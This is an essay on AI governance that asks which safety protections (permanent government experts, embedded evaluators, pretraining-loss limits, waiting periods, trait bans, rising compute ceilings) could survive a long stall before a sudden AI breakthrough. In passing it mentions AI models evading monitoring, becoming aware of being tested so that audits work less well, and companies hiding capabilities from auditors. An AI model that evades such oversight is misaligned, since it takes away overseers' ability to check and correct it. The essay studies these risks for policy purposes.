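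The search for dangerous asteroids has fared better, although the threat is far less likely. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years. In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet crash into Jupiter, and in 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size within ten years. It reached the goal a few years late. By then Congress had set a harder goal of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but NASA had found fewer than half by that deadline. Still, its budget for this work grew from about $4 million a year around 2010 to more than $100 million a decade later, and in 2022 one of its spacecraft changed an asteroid's orbit.

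Several things probably helped the asteroid search survive. It is cheap, no industry loses money because of it, and astronomers want the data for their own research. They find new asteroids every year, so they have results to show even when nothing threatens the Earth, and Congress can compare their progress with a numerical goal. The results also stay useful, because once astronomers have calculated an asteroid's orbit, they can usually rule out a collision for the next century.

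Protections against an AI jump have few of these advantages. Limits on chips would cost some of the world's richest companies a lot of money. Nobody can say what share of possible breakthroughs a government has guarded against, and the job is never finished. Tracking chips comes closest to the asteroid search, because it is fairly cheap and produces useful figures every year.

### Did talk of a slowdown weaken AI rules?

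The release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 was a small test of Leicht's account. The model performed about as well as the company's earlier models on several coding tests, according to *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Some observers declared that AI had reached a plateau. But GPT-5 had set a record by completing half of the software tasks that take a person about two hours and 17 minutes. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that this was exactly on the existing trend. The article blamed the disappointment on technical faults at the launch and on a name that had led people to expect a much larger model. It warned that policymakers would now feel less urgency.

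David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, sounded relieved when he announced that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)). The fuller text of his post in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) makes a narrower claim. Sacks accepted that AI was improving strongly, but he disputed the forecast that one leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. He pointed out that the best models were performing at similar levels and kept overtaking one another.

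That is good evidence against the forecast he attacked but no evidence against a late jump, because Shulman and Sandberg expected gradual progress while compute was scarce, as it was in 2025. Sacks's post is therefore a clear example of the effect Leicht predicted, in which one failed warning discredits warnings in general.

It is harder to find a rule that was dropped because people thought AI was slowing down. Governments had mostly turned away from AI safety before GPT-5 appeared, and for other reasons. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a major AI safety bill in September 2024 (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*). He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. Kraus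 (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, noted that the G7's statement on AI that summer concentrated on prosperity and did not contain the word "safety".

Some protections advanced during the supposed slowdown. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, urged Newsom to oppose a new safety bill, but he signed it in late September 2025, seven weeks after GPT-5's release. A Gallup poll that October also found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development, according to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

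The episode is a weak test because it lasted only a few months and AI companies kept growing throughout, but it does suggest that Leicht was right about how people would treat earlier warnings. Even without a plateau, competition and economic growth gave companies and governments enough reason to push for cutting rules. They would presumably cite a real plateau as another reason.

### What alarm achieved in 2026

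If protections weaken in quiet years, we would expect them to recover once people are alarmed. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently because of the model's hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that no law gave the White House the power to block a model or said when it should. Researchers had spent years proposing frameworks for this situation, but legislators had not adopted one in time. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

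Politicians' interest in AI then grew quickly, but Congress moved slowly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members could not agree and that Trump still opposed regulation.

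The proposals became much stronger. A federal bill in the middle of the year would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models, but it would still have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, there were three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

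The strictest of these bills, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency limit how fast a company increases its AI capabilities or the inputs it uses to develop frontier models. The agency could use that power directly against a jump from a hardware overhang. But most of the act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

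European lawmakers loosened their rules while alarm was rising. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved changes to the EU's AI Act that it described as simplification, along with a ban on apps that create fake nude images (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The changes postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту відтерміновують* on the Ukrainian news site Економічна правда. Supporters said the changes would reduce burdens and protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo, a critic who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU only gave itself more time.

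Alarm in 2026 produced informal pressure within weeks and strong proposals within months, but no major federal law by early December. If a breakthrough ended a stall in AI progress, developers could scale it up on existing chips long before a legislature starting from nothing could pass a law.

### Rules that outlast their reasons

In the AI Impacts survey of technologies that paused, Heninger takes almost the opposite view of how protections change over time. Heninger asked whether governments would ever lift a ban on AI development suddenly and completely, and concluded that they rarely lift any ban that way. Legislatures and agencies exist to respond to problems, usually by adding rules, and they gain little by removing old ones. This tendency is known as the regulatory ratchet.

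Even a temporary ban is likely to last. When it is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists and is now defending the status quo, while the banned industry has less money to fight with. Heninger's examples include President George W. Bush's tax cuts, which were due to end after ten years but which Congress made permanent for most people. Republicans campaigned for years against Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, but once they controlled the whole government, the most they could do was reduce the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Rules on recombinant DNA are still stricter than they were before the 1974 moratorium. Heninger expects a rule to end only if its harm is obvious enough to provoke a much stronger movement against it.

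Heninger cites better evidence from Zach Freitas-Groff's study of more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums after 1900. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation is that people stop thinking about an issue once the vote is over, so few try to change the result.

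This explanation also helps to reconcile Heninger with Sandberg and Leicht. When people lose interest in a law such as a ban, it stays in force because nobody bothers to repeal it, and it needs defending only if somebody attacks it. A programme that needs new money every year, as California's stockpile did, needs somebody to defend it in each budget, so it shrinks or stops when people lose interest.

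Heninger's view therefore applies to legal limits on training, licensing requirements and duties to report new methods. Sandberg's and Leicht's applies to inspectors, government experts and searches for hidden chips, all of which need money and skilled people. It also applies to norms among researchers, which can fade as the people who share them retire. A treaty combines both kinds of protection, so its text can stay in force for decades while inspections decline. In Gan's model, each country pays for monitoring only up to what the agreement is worth to it, so if governments came to doubt the danger, they would cut the monitoring.

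The ratchet also works only once a rule is established. The EU postponed its high-risk rules before they took effect, when no company had adapted to them and no official had a routine to protect. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act would leave it open to postponement too. Under a ban, AI companies might also resist longer than most industries, because the largest earn money from many other products.

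A rule that survives a long stall may no longer suit the hardware it covers. The 16 H100-equivalents that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025. If computing power per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year, the same computing power would cost about $2,600 after 20 years, roughly the price of a good home computer. Governments would then have to inspect private homes, stop enforcing the limit or raise it. If they raised it in step with falling prices, each owner could keep 190 times as much computing power unmonitored by the end of the stall.

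## What kinds of protection could last through a long quiet period?

A protection is most likely to last if it costs little in quiet years or if somebody wants it for another reason. It must also work fast once a breakthrough comes. A *standing measure* is always in force, so it is ready at once, but somebody has to pay for it every year. Governments or companies agree on a *conditional measure* in advance, but it takes effect only when a stated warning sign appears. It costs little until then, but it fails if nobody notices the sign in time.

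### Permanent experts in government

Leicht expects political interest to fade during a plateau, and proposes building expertise in government before that happens. Regulators would have the staff, access and tools to follow AI research whether or not it was in the news, and to anticipate new kinds of AI and the harms they might cause. Research organisations, nonprofits and evaluation companies would support them. Leicht thinks this would work much better than any fixed rules written today, because it depends less on one forecast being right.

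In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives a related reason for not writing detailed rules too early. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 his company could foresee dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons, but not the form they would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma is worse for a late breakthrough, because nobody knows what the new method will be.

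A permanent office of 100 experts would cost $30 million a year, assuming $300,000 for each expert's pay and equipment. That is less than a third of what NASA came to spend each year on its asteroid search. But California let its pandemic stockpile lapse to save even less, so a low cost alone would not protect the office from cuts. The experts would also need regular work that other officials valued, such as testing AI systems before agencies bought them and investigating accidents.

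The office could also continue to exist but lose its best people. Those who stayed might know language models well but fail to recognise a different kind of AI, so a few of them should be paid to follow unfashionable research. Experts can only advise unless the law gives someone the power to act. In the spring of 2026, the White House had to request restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model rather than order them.

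### What would reveal a breakthrough?

The most direct sign would be a sudden rise in the capability that developers get from a given amount of compute. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every six months. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes

log₂ 10 × 6 ≈ 20 months

A method that brought a tenfold gain at once would therefore stand out even in a period of fast progress, and more so in a stall. But testers would need a wide range of tasks, because an alarm based on one kind of task would go off too often. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements made after a model's main training often gave more than a fivefold gain in one area, and occasionally about a hundredfold.

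Developers already have a broader measure called pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on the same data from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The measure detected this change, but the public learned of it nine months after it began. Some of that delay was unavoidable, since it takes several models to show a new trend.

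In December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures and a list of the measure's faults. Loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward good answers. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable reasoning model, o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, against 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

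Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a model that never wrote the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

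Comparisons between companies are difficult too. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss looks lower (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for testing everyone's models. The third party would also have to correct for the difference in tokens, for instance by measuring loss per character.

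Alongside loss, Kaplan proposes tracking the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, he still considers loss a far better guide to capability than total training compute. The additional measures matter most for the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects. An AI that learned in a more brain-like way might not be trained to predict text, in which case it would have no comparable loss, but testers could still measure what it could do.

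A second sign would be a sudden shift of chips to a new use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report, among other things, how they divide their compute. A company that abruptly moves a large share of its chips away from paying customers has probably found a use it values more. Cloud companies could notice the same change in a tenant's chip use without reading its programs. However, an ordinary training run or a new product can look similar, and a method that needs few chips would cause no visible shift.

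The earliest evidence of a jump would usually come from an experiment inside an AI lab. Forethought warns that if AI systems took over AI research, software could improve so fast that measures based on compute would soon be out of date for the leading developers. It recommends continuous monitoring of companies' research progress and tests of the strongest systems they use internally. Both require giving outsiders access before a product is released.

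### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Such access began on a small scale in 2026. From August to October, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They examined unpublished test results and figures on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With teams that small, a government or foundation could afford to keep evaluators in every leading laboratory through a very long stall.

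METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers could not check much of the result. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That would be a good reason for secrecy in a hardware overhang, but officials would still need to see the evidence. Evaluators should therefore be free to show it to a government body in confidence.

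Full access would not settle every question either. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

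METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold therefore needs an outside judge and a rule for doubtful cases. For example, the rule could require a company to treat a threshold as crossed once its evaluators think there is a one-in-four chance that it has been.

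OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication. An assessor whose scope did not cover new training methods might never hear of a breakthrough, and even a short delay could matter if the jump took only a few months.

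Critics doubt that companies should have this much control over their own supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it. A company can also withdraw access that it grants voluntarily. During a stall, a laboratory short of money might see no reason to keep hosting inspectors who had found nothing for years. A legal duty to admit them would last longer, though it would not help if the breakthrough came from a small company that nobody thought worth inspecting.

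### When a warning comes too late

A conditional measure has to take effect before the jump is over, however good its indicators and wording are. Suppose officials take two months to detect a breakthrough and four more to confirm it, agree that the condition has been met and order companies to stop. If the jump takes three months, the order comes three months after it ends.

Stopping the jump just before it ends would achieve little, so the real deadline is earlier. If a developer increases the compute behind a new method 98-fold over three months, at a steady rate, it passes a tenfold increase after about six weeks:

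3 × ln 10 ÷ ln 98 ≈ 1.5 months

Governments can respond faster or require a standing delay, which is a fixed wait before anyone may scale up a new method. Times in the table start from the day the developer is ready to scale up, and this assumes that officials can start looking for the breakthrough that day.

| Time to detect and act | Standing delay | Tenfold increase | Jump ends | When the measure takes effect |
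|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | Month 1.5 | Month 3 | 3 months after the jump |
| 6 months | 14 days | Month 2 | Month 3.5 | 2.5 months after the jump |
| 6 months | 60 days | Month 3.5 | Month 5 | 1 month after the jump |
| 6 months | 90 days | Month 4.5 | Month 6 | As the jump ends |
| 6 months | 5 months | Month 6.5 | Month 8 | Before the tenfold increase |
| 1 month | None | Month 1.5 | Month 3 | Before the tenfold increase |

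A one-month response is conceivable only if most of the work is done beforehand. Companies would have to report unusual gains within days, and an official would need the power to issue a temporary order without waiting for a new law or a meeting of ministers. Regular drills would help, because a procedure that nobody has used for 15 years is unlikely to work the first time.

Fast responses also bring more false alarms. Suppose that a breakthrough has a 2% chance of arriving in any year, that the alarm catches 90% of breakthroughs, and that it goes off by mistake in 5% of years without one. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

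(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

Nearly three out of four alarms would be false, and an order to shut down the whole industry would probably not last beyond the first false alarm. A better first response would be to hold one method at its current scale for a month while inspectors examined it. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, there would be about one in 20 years, which might be useful as a drill.

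Under Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits on loss, the limit applies from the start and developers have to earn the right to cross it. This avoids a late response, since nobody has to declare an emergency. He expects new capabilities to appear once the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, the company's measure of loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. But the limit would not apply to a new kind of AI that could not be scored on the same scale.

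### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November 2026 outline for a federal law includes a standing delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but wants it to go more slowly. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and would have five parts:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally;
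- compulsory outside testing, with government power to block a model's release, training or internal use;
- outside evaluators with roughly the access that employees have;
- a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to improve later ones;
- capability thresholds that companies may cross only if safety and security have kept up.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh reports that Amodei describes the company's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

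A waiting period is unusual in that it places almost no burden on companies during a stall. If no company produces a much stronger model, no company has to wait, so the industry has little reason to campaign for repeal. When such a model appears, the waiting period starts automatically.

But the wait would limit only part of a jump from a hardware overhang. The company could not use the new model to design its successors, but it could run a million copies for customers. Its staff could also use older AI to help apply the new method to a larger training run. To slow the use of spare chips, the law would also have to make companies wait before scaling up the method.

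Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude models to reach a decisive level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. With Amodei's own figures, the total would be 360 to 540 days, which is a more serious delay but still short for an unsolved research problem.

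Larsen and colleagues also object that a waiting period creates a small overhang of its own. The stronger model is ready before the wait ends, so research can speed up abruptly afterward. Hardware would add little to this, since compute that grows 2.5-fold a year grows only about 25% in 90 days. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested requiring companies to release a model publicly before using it for their own research. That would let outsiders see the model, but Mowshowitz fears it would create perverse incentives. It could reward a company for releasing a dangerous model early.

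The outline's political prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it was received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Both spoke to Newsweek for *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

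### Banning traits instead of compute

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a stricter approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

A list of traits would still apply after a late breakthrough, because it covers what a system can do, however few chips the system needs. A more efficient method would let a system stay below a limit on compute. The new department could also keep experts employed through a plateau.

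The list is hard to draw up. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in Reason, argues that the bill would cover systems already in use. If so, enforcing it would mean shutting down products people rely on, and governments might choose not to. A narrower list would be easier to enforce but more likely to miss an unfamiliar kind of AI. Inspectors may also be unable to confirm that a system has a banned trait until someone has built and tested it, which is too late for the ban to prevent it. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is closer to what Amodei's waiting period targets.

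A pause on all advanced AI development would also be the hardest measure to maintain if progress stalled. Companies would blame the pause for the stall, and nobody could prove them wrong.

### Protections that are useful anyway

Some protections, most clearly computer security, would be worth having even if no breakthrough ever came. While Anthropic delayed its next model, its staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. A company has good reason to do this during a stall because thieves can steal customers' data and existing models whether or not AI is improving. After a breakthrough, the same defences would make it harder for rivals to steal the method and scale it up on their own chips.

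Security for the chips themselves could work in a similar way. A chip that reports its location helps its owner find stolen equipment and helps a government enforce export controls. In an emergency, officials could also use these reports to see who had enough hardware to scale up a new method. The cost is modest if manufacturers build the feature into each new generation, and older chips without it drop out of use over the years. But buyers may fear that a foreign government could use the feature to spy on them or switch off their chips. And if export controls ended during a stall, governments would lose their main reason to require it.

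Outside testing can also stay useful through a long quiet period. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* models it on aviation, where regulators test aircraft and can ground them. Third parties would test whether AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether humans could lose control of it, and whether it could automate AI research in ways that could worsen the other dangers. After 20 years without a breakthrough, banks and hospitals would still want to know whether an AI system could be hacked.

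However, the commercial demand is for finding faults in finished products, and a jump could happen inside a laboratory before there is a product to sell. The June proposal applied only to models above a compute threshold, which a very efficient method might never reach. Amodei's November outline is better in one respect because it would also cover training and internal use. Testing companies could also have trouble surviving a stall, since they would have fewer new models to test. Governments might have to pay for repeated tests of existing systems to preserve the skills.

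These protections would probably last longest, but they are the least direct. None of them would stop a company from scaling up its own discovery. With them in place, others would know who had the hardware, the method would spread more slowly, and trained testers would remain available, which would make a waiting period or an emergency order easier to enforce.

### How should a limit end?

A limit that lasts for years and then disappears can cause the jump it was meant to prevent. In a post on overhangs for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman lists several ways a ceiling on training compute could end suddenly. It might expire or end when a stated condition is met. A government might repeal it because attitudes had changed or a rival had made an alarming advance, or a court might strike it down.

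A rival's advance is the most worrying of these if the breakthrough comes late. News that another country had found the missing method would be the most likely reason for abolishing the ceiling, even though it would also be the best reason to keep it.

Stein-Perlman advises lawmakers to decide in advance when a ceiling will end and what will follow it, and prefers a ceiling that rises gradually or continued safety testing of training runs. Suppose that a ceiling has held developers to 1/98 of the compute they could otherwise use, and that it then rises tenfold a year while available compute keeps growing 2.5-fold. The gap shrinks fourfold a year and closes after

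ln 98 ÷ ln (10 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 3.3 years

Developers would eventually get the same compute as under a sudden repeal, but safety researchers would have more than three years to study systems of intermediate strength. If the ceiling only doubled each year, more slowly than compute grew, the surplus would keep growing and a later repeal would do more damage.

A rising ceiling on compute can still allow a sudden jump in capability, because a training method ten times as efficient has the same effect as raising the ceiling tenfold overnight. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research into better training methods, so that a leak or a broken promise could not release a stock of unused discoveries at once.

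Continued testing adapts more easily to new methods because it depends on what a system can do. Developers could start a new method on a small number of chips and scale up only after the system passes a set of tests at each level. This is slower to administer than a numerical threshold in law, and the tests may become less reliable as models improve. Pachocki expects that models will become more aware of being tested and that current ways of auditing their behaviour will work less well.

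A scheduled ceiling and system tests can support each other. A law could let the ceiling rise on a published schedule but stop it at any level where a system failed its tests. It could also keep the ceiling in place, rising at the scheduled pace, if the testing agency lost its funding or a court removed its powers.
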